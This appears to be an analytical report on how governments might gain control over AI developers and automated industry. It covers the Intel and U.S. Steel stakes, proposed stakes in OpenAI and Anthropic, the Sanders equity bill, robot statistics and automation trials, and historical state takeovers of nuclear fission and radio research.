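On 22 August 2025 the chipmaker Intel agreed to issue the Commerce Department up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the government would pay about $8.9 billion in return. Most of this was grant money it had already awarded Intel, and the rest was for a programme to make secure chips.

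The department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any others. It can vote freely only on a few matters, such as a proposal that would break the agreement or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. The exception for harm to the relationship is broad, but the department holds less than a tenth of the votes and can use them only on questions that reach shareholders. GovCon Wire reported that the government got no board seat and no special right to information.

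Intel also issued warrants, which are the closest the deal comes to government control over a business decision. They let the government buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51% within five years. Intel may still sell that business, but a sale would let the government buy shares cheaply at the other shareholders' expense. By June 2026 Intel's share price had risen about fourfold since the deal, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, so the warrants were a much stronger deterrent to a sale.

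The U.S. government has a golden share in U.S. Steel, meaning it can veto specified decisions while owning little or none of the company. In June 2025, President Trump allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel on condition that both companies signed a national security agreement. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) sets out the terms.

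| Right | Intel | U.S. Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Up to 9.9% | One special share |
| Income | Dividends and any rise in the share price | None |
| Votes | With the board, apart from a few exceptions | None, apart from choosing one director |
| Board seat | None | One |
| Information | No special rights | A committee of directors reports to the government |
| Vetoes | None | Cutting promised investment, moving the headquarters, moving jobs or production abroad, closing certain plants, and others |
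| Sale by the government | Allowed after a year, in broad public offerings | Forbidden |

Spotlight PA (2025) quoted the veto provision, which requires the consent of "Donald J. Trump" or someone he chooses while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The White House said the share belonged to whoever was president, which contradicts the provision.

Trump soon used the power. In September 2025, *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Trump had stopped the company from closing a plant in Granite City, Illinois. Two months later, in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025), he authorized a Commerce Department official to exercise the vetoes and appointed one of the department's lawyers to a board seat that the companies had described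 as one for an independent director.

The government could demand these terms because a foreign buyer needed the president's approval. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official, told S&P Global (2025) that the golden share did much the same as the conditions officials often attach to foreign takeovers. An American AI developer with no foreign buyer doesn't need that approval, so the government would need either the developer's agreement or some other source of pressure, such as an export licence.

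If an AI developer issued a golden share to a government, the list of vetoes would show which decision rights had moved. The government would gain part of the decision on release if it could veto publishing the weights, even if it had paid nothing and owned almost none of the company. If it could only veto moving the headquarters, all five decision rights would stay with the company.

### The talks of June and July 2026

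According to the Cato Institute (2026), the U.S. government had taken direct stakes in 12 private companies by early 2026 and was the largest shareholder in most of them. The companies were in industries such as chips and mining. In early June, NOTUS reported that senior officials had discussed acquiring shares in major AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. The companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and the government might pay the returns to households.

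Trump confirmed the talks on 5 June. He described a plan in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). He said he expected to meet the big developers the following week. He was still exploring the idea on 22 June (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake and had proposed that its American competitors do the same. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI declined to comment and that none of the other developers had said it would take part.

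Altman had raised the idea of a government stake in OpenAI more than a year before the dispute over GPT-5.6, so that dispute can at most explain why OpenAI pressed the offer when it did. The timing still invites suspicion, because OpenAI had limited the model's release at the government's request a week earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions theories that Altman wanted to befriend Trump or win government contracts.

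A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Leddy notes in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Anthropic has called for national sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Anthropic therefore supports the general idea of sharing AI's gains through public funds, but it isn't known to have offered any of its own shares.

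No agreement to give the US government a stake in a frontier developer was publicly known by early December 2026. NOTUS's sources said the legal route was unclear. Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who points out that the United States has no sovereign wealth fund and that a president can't create one by executive order. If the money went to the Treasury instead, Congress would have to approve each use of it, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026).

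Outsiders would probably learn quickly of a government stake in a listed company. Intel announced its agreement the day it signed it, and filed a notice detailing the voting terms three days later. An unlisted company could keep such terms private for longer.

### Senator Sanders's plan for half the shares

On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock, in shares. The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in sales from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics as well as models. According to Leddy, companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part within 90 days. This requirement would address the difficulty of separating an AI laboratory inside Google or Meta from the rest of the company, though 90 days is very little time to do it.

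Sen. Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would hold shares in AI companies. A seven-member commission would use the votes to block harmful decisions and promote helpful ones, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The plan as announced also gave the government as many board seats as the other shareholders, according to Fortune (2026).

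Half the votes would normally be enough to block a decision that needs a majority, but not to force one through. The commission could therefore stop a training run or a release that came before shareholders or an evenly divided board, but the company would still have to propose it. This would partially transfer several decision rights to a body that the president doesn't fully control.

The American Action Forum, a policy group critical of the bill, objects that it would put representatives of the same commission on the boards of competing companies. American antitrust law generally forbids one person to be a director of two competitors, because the companies might stop competing. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating the companies' competitive conduct, but the Forum doubts anyone could enforce this when all the representatives have the same goals.

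Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he couldn't support a 50% stake. The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call (2026), so it is weak evidence of a coming transfer of power. The same bill with Republican sponsors would deserve much more attention.

### Nationalizing companies that fail

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the researcher Nathan Sanders propose full public ownership of the leading developers if investors lose confidence in them. They argue that frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only slightly behind. The companies might therefore fail as investments even if their products remain useful to millions of people.

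Public laboratories would then develop the models, and the data centres would run like water or electricity utilities. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would receive civil service pay. Schneier and Sanders hope this would make the models more open and more responsive to the public. They point to public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore.

This plan would transfer all five decision rights. But the government would need to keep enough skilled researchers to use those rights, and Schneier and Sanders accept that researchers unhappy with the pay could leave. A bankrupt developer might also attract a private buyer, since larger technology companies would want its staff and models.

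The financial collapse they describe had not happened by autumn. Fortune reported in November, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, though the company made an operating loss of $567 million. An observer would have to follow the companies' cash and debts for early warning of this kind of nationalization, but would learn nothing from them about most other routes to state control.

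### What 5% of Anthropic would carry

A large investment in an AI company can bring little control over it. According to Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, dated 26 October 2026, the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most directors. Fortune described the arrangement that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

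Imagine that the government received 5% of Anthropic on the terms reported for OpenAI. The other shareholders have 49.9% of the votes between them. Assuming that those votes follow equity, so that each percent of the company carries an equal part of them, the government would have:

5% × 49.9% ≈ 2.5% of the votes

Even a 2.5% share of the votes overstates the government's power, because the founders hold a majority and the government could never change a result they had agreed on. Under the same assumption, half the equity would carry about 25% of the votes, and all of it would carry 49.9%. Senator Sanders's bill would therefore give the public much less control over Anthropic than a 50% stake suggests, unless the law also overrode the founders' share of the votes.

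A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock. Shareholders don't decide those appointments, so a government would need influence over the trust to choose the directors, or a contract that gave it a seat.

The founders lose voting control once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. If the special votes then disappeared and nothing replaced them, the government's 5% stake would carry 5% of the vote, which could decide some matters. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. A change to either arrangement could give an existing stake more power without the government buying more shares.

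### R Street's objections

The R Street Institute opposes government ownership of AI companies in any form and makes four main arguments.

If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, and new competitors would suffer. Companies would try to please politicians instead of customers. The United States would give up the private competition that put it ahead of other countries. Officials could also pressure companies over their models' answers, which would threaten free speech.

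Good evidence supports the argument about political favours. R Street cites the economist Alfred Kahn's observation that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to identify the public interest with the companies they rely on. It also cites the Granite City plant, which U.S. Steel wanted to close because it was losing money.

R Street is less convincing when it treats every kind of stake alike. OpenAI's reported proposal would give the government the same share of each leading developer. That would not favour one of them over another, though it might favour all of them over smaller competitors. On free speech, R Street's main example of official intimidation is the head of the Federal Communications Commission threatening broadcasters' licences, but officials could apply that pressure without the government owning any shares in the broadcasters.

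R Street prefers broad taxes and general regulations to government stakes. A tax could raise money for the public without giving officials any rights inside a company. That would suit Trump's stated aim but not Senator Sanders's, because Sanders also wants the voting rights that come with shares.

### A step towards control, or a reason to protect the company

Some critics expect a small stake to grow into control. The Cato Institute notes that the government's deals include options to increase its stakes later. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion", and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that Sacks was also worried about what Democrats might do with the stakes. That concern is sensible, because the next administration may use rights that a friendly one never did.

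The two deals of 2025 give this reading limited support. The government can veto some decisions at U.S. Steel, but it had that power from the first day rather than building it up from a passive holding. At Intel it agreed to vote with the board, which a government planning to run the company would be unlikely to want.

Others worry that a stake would give the government a financial reason to protect the company. Axios calculated that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that officials might become less willing to enforce safety rules that reduced the value of the government's investment. Outside AI, Sandler's *State Capitalism in America* found that government departments had promised to use state power to make their holdings more valuable.

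A 5% stake might not be worth enough to change policy, however. In June private investors valued OpenAI at $850 billion, so 5% would have been worth $42.5 billion. If a fund paid out 5% of that each year, the rate Sanders's office uses for its own plan, each of about 340 million Americans would get roughly $6 a year. Few voters would oppose a safety rule to protect that sum, although a president who had promised to make them rich might be reluctant to see the shares fall.

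The two readings predict different behaviour. If a stake is a step towards control, later agreements would probably add vetoes or board seats, or the government would start voting against management. If it mainly protects the company, officials would probably go easier on developers the government partly owns than on others. In June 2026 Anthropic received an order and OpenAI only a request, but this difference can't settle the question because the government owned no part of either company.

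A small passive stake fits the second reading better and is very weak evidence of a coming transfer of power. A financial crisis could still lead from such a stake to government control, because a government that already owned 5% would have an extra reason to rescue the company and could set conditions for doing so. During the financial crisis of 2008 and after, the US government bought shares in troubled banks and carmakers, but as DeHaven told PBS, it meant to rescue them and get out, and it did. Control gained through a rescue can therefore be temporary if the government sells its shares.

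### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

In August 2025, the US government agreed to buy a stake of about 10% in Intel, which designs and manufactures chips, for $8.9 billion. The money came from federal grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet paid. The stake gives the government limited control. It has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, less than two weeks after his resignation. The board cited input from the US government and said his return posed no national security risk. Trump claimed credit, NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*. A Justice Department official told a Senate hearing on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, Newsweek reported, but senators signalled that their investigation would continue.

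These facts fit at least three explanations. The board may have wanted Huang back and asked officials only whether there was a security problem. Officials may have had an informal veto, so that the board would not have acted without their approval. Or Trump may have pressed a reluctant board to reinstate Huang. Trump's claim does little to show which is right, because a president loses nothing by taking credit for a popular decision. The board's statement is better evidence that officials had a part in the decision, but it mentions their input only on security.

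Nvidia had reason to listen to the US government regardless of who owned its shares, because it needs the government's permission to sell advanced chips to China. The Cato Institute reports that the administration demanded a cut of those sales in exchange for lifting export controls. The government thus used its licensing power to obtain a claim to income, one of the main benefits of ownership.

There is no publicly known disagreement between the board and the government, so the case can't show who had the final say. It should be listed only as a possible case of influence, and marked as uncertain. Minutes showing that the board had decided against Huang and changed its mind after a call from an official would be evidence of strong influence. A written agreement giving officials the right to approve Nvidia's next chief executive would be evidence of control over a chip supplier's management,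 but not over any developer's models.

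## Automated factories and robots under state direction

Control over an AI model gives a government more power if the model can run factories. Automated industrial capacity means factories, robots and supply chains that can produce goods, including more robots, with little human labour. Whether it strengthens a state depends on how much production is automated and on who can direct the output.

A state gains something new only when it directs a factory that also needs hardly any workers, because it can then get weapons or robots with almost nobody's agreement. A state arsenal with 10,000 workers makes what the ministry orders, but the workers can refuse to work. A car plant with 10,000 robots needs few workers, but it makes what customers will pay for, and its owner can refuse to supply the army.

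### People who can refuse

Even dictators rely on other people to stay in power, as Forethought points out in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and workers can strike, so a ruler has to keep enough of these people content or afraid. If robots and AI systems could do their work, the ruler would have less reason to care what these people wanted, and they would lose their best means of stopping the ruler.

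Soldiers and workers were never a very reliable check on rulers, since most of them obey most orders, including bad ones. But even rare refusals can restrain a ruler who can't predict when they will come.

Automated factories remove only part of a ruler's dependence on people. They replace workers, but the ruler would still need soldiers to fight and officials to collect taxes. The factories could, however, build machines to replace some of these people, such as armed drones that need no pilot.

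A developer could also train the model that runs a factory to refuse certain orders, such as an order to arm a coup. The power to refuse would then pass from thousands of workers to whoever trains the model and can change it afterwards. If the army could forbid the developer from changing a deployed model, as Memorandum 11 envisages, the developer might not be able to add such refusals later.

### Suppliers, technicians, electricity and owners

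A factory without workers still depends on people elsewhere. Its robots contain motors, gears, sensors and chips from many companies, and those companies' staff and governments can withhold these parts. China is the largest buyer of robots and wants to be self-reliant, but foreign suppliers provided 45% of the industrial robots it installed in 2025. Their installations grew by 27% that year, compared with 15% for Chinese suppliers, according to *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The 45% share only roughly measures China's dependence on other countries, because foreign brands may build their robots in China, where the state could take over the plants.

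Automated factories still need people to repair the machines. Suppose automation cuts a factory's staff from 5,000 production workers to 50 technicians. Each technician would be much harder to replace than a production worker, so a walkout by all 50 could stop the factory. But a government would find it easier to bribe, watch or threaten 50 people than 5,000.

The need for electricity is a weaker obstacle for a state that already controls the grid. Private ownership protects a factory from state control only as far as the courts and police enforce it, and in the United States, priority orders under the Defense Production Act can already override an owner's choice of customer. Dependence on foreign suppliers is the strongest obstacle, because a government can't simply order another country to deliver a part.

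### Robots that help make robots

When people do the work, a company that wants to double its output usually has to find more workers. If robots do the work and also build robots, the workforce can grow along with output. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note published by Forethought, divide this process into three stages:

- AI directs human workers, who supply the hands.
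- Fully autonomous factories build robots and more factories.
- Nanotechnology takes over, with machines that build things at the scale of atoms.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the process to start only after AI has greatly increased the world's capacity for mental work, and to move more slowly than AI itself improves. Even so, they think the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days.

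A government that controlled automated factories would have to choose between more weapons now and more factories later. Suppose each factory robot can build one more robot in a year, and none wear out. If 1,000 robots do nothing else, there will be 2,000 after one year and 8,000 after three. If the army instead uses half the robots each year to make drones, there will be only 3,375 after three years.

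The general rule for steady growth is:

stock later = stock now × 2^(years ÷ doubling time)

A stock that doubles every year grows by a factor of eight in three years, while one that doubles every four years grows by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7. If two countries started with equal stocks and grew at these rates, the faster one would have almost five times as much as the other after three years.

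Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a podcast episode about the economy after AI matches human abilities, describes an estimate that an economy with free labour would double roughly every year. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to work out how fast an economy could reproduce its own machines. The episode presents the result as holding even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

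The assumption of free labour is the weak point, because even if robots can do 95% of the jobs in a supply chain, people still have to do the other 5%, and a shortage of those people can delay the rest of the chain. The episode also argues that scarce raw materials do not strictly limit growth. That may be true over decades, but a new mine often takes more than three years to open.

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in growth from automated factories and robots. Such a regime could lose the race to build the best AI and still dominate industry. One plausible reason is that it can assign land, electricity and permits to factories without waiting for courts or local voters. But a government that ignores objections can also spend heavily on factories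 that produce nothing useful.

### Where the robots are

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counts the robots in the world's factories. Most are mechanical arms that repeat programmed movements. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number in use rose by 9% in 2025. At that rate, the number would grow by about 30% in three years and double in about eight, so no industrial explosion had begun.

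The figures by country come from Xinhua and from 李 (2026), in *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场*.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | about 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |

China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots. Installations in the European Union fell by 11% (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*).

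Countries rank differently by robot density, which IFR defines as the number of working industrial robots relative to the number of employees. In IFR's June 2026 figures, South Korea had 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, Germany 449, Japan 446 and China 166. China therefore had about 60 manufacturing employees for every robot, and South Korea about eight. The Chinese government still depends on a very large industrial workforce, regardless of how many robots its factories buy. The three most automated countries in this list are democracies, so automation alone doesn't give power to a ruler.

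China's government steers the robotics industry. Its plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of the industrial system and aims to turn AI research towards physical uses, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The federation's president, Jane Heffner, credited China's success in modernizing its industry to a national robotics strategy that began ten years earlier. But encouraging companies to buy robots doesn't determine what each factory makes. The largest buyers in 2025 were the electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries, as one would expect from ordinary commercial demand. The plan is good evidence that the state influences automation but weak evidence that it directs what factories produce. The government has other ways to direct companies, which robot statistics don't measure.

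The statistics also arrive late. The federation published its 2025 figures on 24 September 2026, almost nine months after the year ended. This delay hardly matters at present growth rates, but a stock that doubled every year would have grown by about two-thirds by then.

### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Programmed robot arms are good at repeating one movement in a fixed place. Developers are now trying to build AI models that would let robots handle loose objects and changing scenes, and so take over more of the factory work that people still do.

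Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. In a factory trial, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They picked loose metal brackets from a bin and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. Another AI model tracked the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

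凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) noted that Google did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long they worked or how fast the line ran. A rate of 96% could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts, and the true rate might then easily be as low as 80%. It is also unclear whether an attempt means one bracket or a full container. If it means one bracket, and a container needs ten, only about two-thirds of the containers would be right the first time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%), and people would have to correct the rest.

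Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and lost little performance when it moved to the real line (宋, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026). If other tasks need as little training, the method could spread quickly. But performance varies widely between tasks. In Google's own tests, the model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52% (智东西, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, 2026). Its predecessor had failed at both every time.

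No government is known to have had any say over what the robots in the trial produced. Mercedes-Benz owns the plants, Apptronik makes the robots and Google decides who gets the model. A state that wanted the output would have to deal with all three.

### General models in control of robots

Some of the best robot controllers are now general language models, the same kind of product whose release and use the US government tried to control in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of these models in November on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks came from homes and light industry. On each task, a model got five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

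GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra's perfect scores included one on the task closest to factory work, fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor. But across 90 attempts, all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

A simulation leaves out worn gears, slippery parts and people walking past, so a real robot might do worse. But a factory would give a model far more than five practice attempts.

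Results on real robots are lower but rising fast. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The model succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It was also the first model to unfold a T-shirt in this test, after 143 failed attempts by other models. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, found in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. It also found that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

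If general models come to run factories, the five decision rights will extend to physical production. Suppose a drone maker's robots run on a model that Larch, the invented developer, hosts on its own servers. Larch could stop the factory by withdrawing the model, and a ministry that took over Larch's right to withdraw it could do the same without dealing with the drone maker.

### Automated weapons production

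Robot counts don't show how much of a country's weapons production is automated, and armies and their suppliers have reasons to keep the details secret. News about autonomous weapons is also weak evidence, because a factory that makes pilotless drones may still employ many people. In January 2025, the American arms company Anduril announced a large factory in Ohio for autonomous aircraft and other weapons, and promised more than 4,000 jobs.

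Outsiders can sometimes compare a factory's deliveries with its employment. If deliveries tripled while the workforce stayed the same, automation would be one explanation. The factory might also have switched to a simpler design or started buying finished parts it used to make.

### Thresholds for automation and state direction

Three measures would help show whether a state is gaining automated capacity. The numbers below are suggestions, since nobody has tested them against past cases.

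| Measure | Threshold | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | A 90% fall for a complete product, with suppliers and repairs included | The factory moved the work to its suppliers |
| Robots made by robots | Output of robots doubles in a year while the whole supply chain hires almost nobody | The company sold robots from stock or had idle machines |
| Government claims on output | Officials can choose what a factory makes without its owner's consent | The government is only a large customer |

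Observers can easily overestimate how much labour robots have replaced if they count hours only in the final factory. Suppose a drone takes 100 hours of work there and 150 hours at suppliers. If robots cut the factory's share to 10 hours, the company can truthfully announce a 90% reduction at the factory. But the total has fallen only from 250 hours to 160, or 36%, and a strike at the suppliers would still stop production.

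The share of robots made by robots also needs a strict definition. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used robots to build robots for decades without explosive growth in production, because people still design, supply, install and repair them. A better test is whether robot production can keep growing without more people in the supply chain.

The terms of a government's claim on a factory matter more than the amount it claims. An army that buys 60% of a factory's drones has influence if the owner can decline to renew the contract. The defence ministry has control if a subsidy agreement lets it switch the same factory from delivery drones to armed ones, even if it never uses the clause. Governments often negotiate subsidies before construction starts, so a published agreement could give outsiders a year or more of warning.

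A claim of this kind on a factory with thousands of workers would leave those workers able to refuse. A claim on factories that had also passed the threshold for labour hours would be a stronger sign, particularly if the factories made robots or weapons.

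## How control passed to the state in earlier technologies

No state has yet taken over automated factories, so any threshold for such a takeover is partly a guess. There are dated records for older technologies, however. The US government took control of nuclear fission and kept it for decades. It took over radio during a war and then gave much of it back. It also tried for more than twenty years to restrict civilian cryptography, the science of codes, before mostly giving up.

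### Nuclear fission, 1939–1946

In the case of the atomic bomb, the state took over decisions from university physicists rather than a weapon from a company. In early 1939 the physicists chose their own experiments and published what they liked. Private foundations paid for most of their uranium work in 1939 and 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an Energy Department history.

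The demand for secrecy came from the physicists. A uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, and if enough of them split other nuclei, the result is a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would use one to build a bomb. In March 1939 Szilard and some friends persuaded physicists at Columbia University to hold back their measurements of these neutrons, and leading British scientists promised support.

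The plan failed because one group, Frédéric Joliot's in Paris, refused. Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret* that Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and that the group feared losing credit and funding to anyone who did publish. A mistaken American press release had also convinced them that the news was already out. Their next paper, in April, helped prompt official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

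A second attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded. As late as 27 April 1940, an admiral told Szilard that the scientists could censor themselves if they wished, and the government did nothing. Then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which decided what to withhold. Within weeks, as German troops overran France, the committee controlled all American publication on the subject. Shortly before, in late May, Szilard had persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that, without Turner realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb.

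Historians disagree about who made this decision. Gosling credits Vannevar Bush, head of the government's new National Defense Research Committee, with blocking publication. Smyth, in the official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, calls the arrangement purely voluntary, and Weart found no government participation in it. Smyth was a physicist on the project and Weart used the participants' letters, so their accounts are more reliable. The scientists probably still had the right to disclose their findings in the summer of 1940, even though they had stopped using it.

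Outsiders could see that physicists were withholding papers. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" and noted that *The Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western papers on fission had stopped appearing, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

The US government began funding uranium research shortly before physicists stopped publishing theirs. President Roosevelt's Uranium Committee first met on 21 October 1939, and the Army and Navy provided $6,000 in February 1940. The first research contract, for $40,000, went to Columbia that November. A year later the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million. Uranium still ranked near the bottom of secret weapons research by spending only weeks before Vannevar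 Bush announced an all-out effort to build the bomb.

Staff clearance began in June 1940, when the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) absorbed the Uranium Committee. The NDRC removed the Uranium Committee's military members. But it also copied the armed services' security rules, which required clearances for all employees, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Bush barred foreign-born scientists from the committee, although refugees had started the effort. Breit continued to consult two of those refugees, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller.

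From late 1941 Vannevar Bush ran the atomic bomb work through a civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, but he proposed that the Army take over once full-scale construction began. By May 1942 scientists had five promising ways to make the explosive material, and pursuing all of them would cost about $500 million. The Army also offered better security and, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, engineers with construction experience. The Army set up the Manhattan District on 13 August 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge of its part of the project on 17 September. On 1 May 1943 it took over the research contracts too, which Smyth treats as the start of complete Army control.

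The Army's involvement gave the Manhattan Project priority ratings for materials. The project received its first rating in July 1942, and in September it gained authority to put the top rating, AAA, on its own orders when lower ones would not do. According to the Manhattan District's own history (1947), officials kept the project's general rating level with that of other war construction to avoid attracting attention. Anyone who saw only that rating would have been misled, because a separate list, which officials used to assign workers and schedule production, put the project at the top.

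By 1943 Groves could overrule the security staff. Army investigators suspected Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the bomb laboratory, because of his past communist associations, and he had been running the laboratory for months on an interim clearance. In July Groves ordered a full clearance "without delay", calling Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project".

Legal ownership passed to the state last, after the war. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new civilian commission the owner of all fissionable material in the United States and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Private owners lost their title but received compensation. The Act also took the programme away from the Army. A military committee could object to the commission's decisions through the service secretaries, but the president made the final decision. Congress dropped the requirement of state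 title in August 1964, according to notes to the US Code, so that part of the transfer lasted eighteen years.

### Radio, 1914–1920

The Navy was the largest American user of radio in the technology's early years. A 1912 law let the president close or take over stations during war or "public peril or disaster".

Most of the early signs came while the United States was neutral. In August 1914 President Wilson ordered radio stations not to help either side in the European war, and the Navy put censors in several private stations. American Marconi, the main commercial operator and a subsidiary of a British company, forwarded a British cruiser's request for supplies without showing it to the censor. The company denied that the Navy had any authority over its messages and sued, but the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The Navy then closed the station involved for almost four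 months. It also took over the operation of two stations that exchanged messages with Germany, one in 1914 and the other in 1915. In December 1915 it asked commercial operators to enrol for service in a future war, according to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963).

The military took command of radio on 6 April 1917, when the United States entered the First World War. Wilson's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917) used the 1912 law to take over the stations the government needed and close the others. Private citizens could no longer lawfully operate a transmitter or even a receiver, according to United States Early Radio History. The first censors had arrived 32 months earlier, but this was poor evidence of a coming takeover, because any neutral government might have wanted censors.

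Josephus Daniels, the navy secretary, wanted the Navy to keep control of radio permanently. He had asked Congress in December 1916 to provide for buying every commercial station, and when Congress didn't act, the Navy cited wartime necessity and bought many of them anyway. The New York Herald (1918) reported that the purchases raised the number of naval stations from 58 to 111. One congressman accused Daniels of spending public money on something a committee had refused to approve.

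On 16 January 1919 the committee unanimously shelved the bill for a government monopoly on radio. The war was over, Marconi had organised strong opposition, and the Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses of Congress. In July Wilson approved the return of private stations, effective 1 March 1920. The Navy kept the coastal stations it had bought.

The US Navy had more success with its other aim, stopping Britain from dominating world radio. In early 1919 General Electric was negotiating to sell British Marconi 24 of its Alexanderson alternators, the best transmitters for transatlantic radio, for more than $3 million. Two naval officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, asked General Electric's directors not to sell, and Bullard told the company that the president took an interest. No written order from Wilson survives, so Howeth has to infer the president's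 role from circumstantial evidence. General Electric gave up the sale. It then bought out the British shareholders of American Marconi and founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October 1919.

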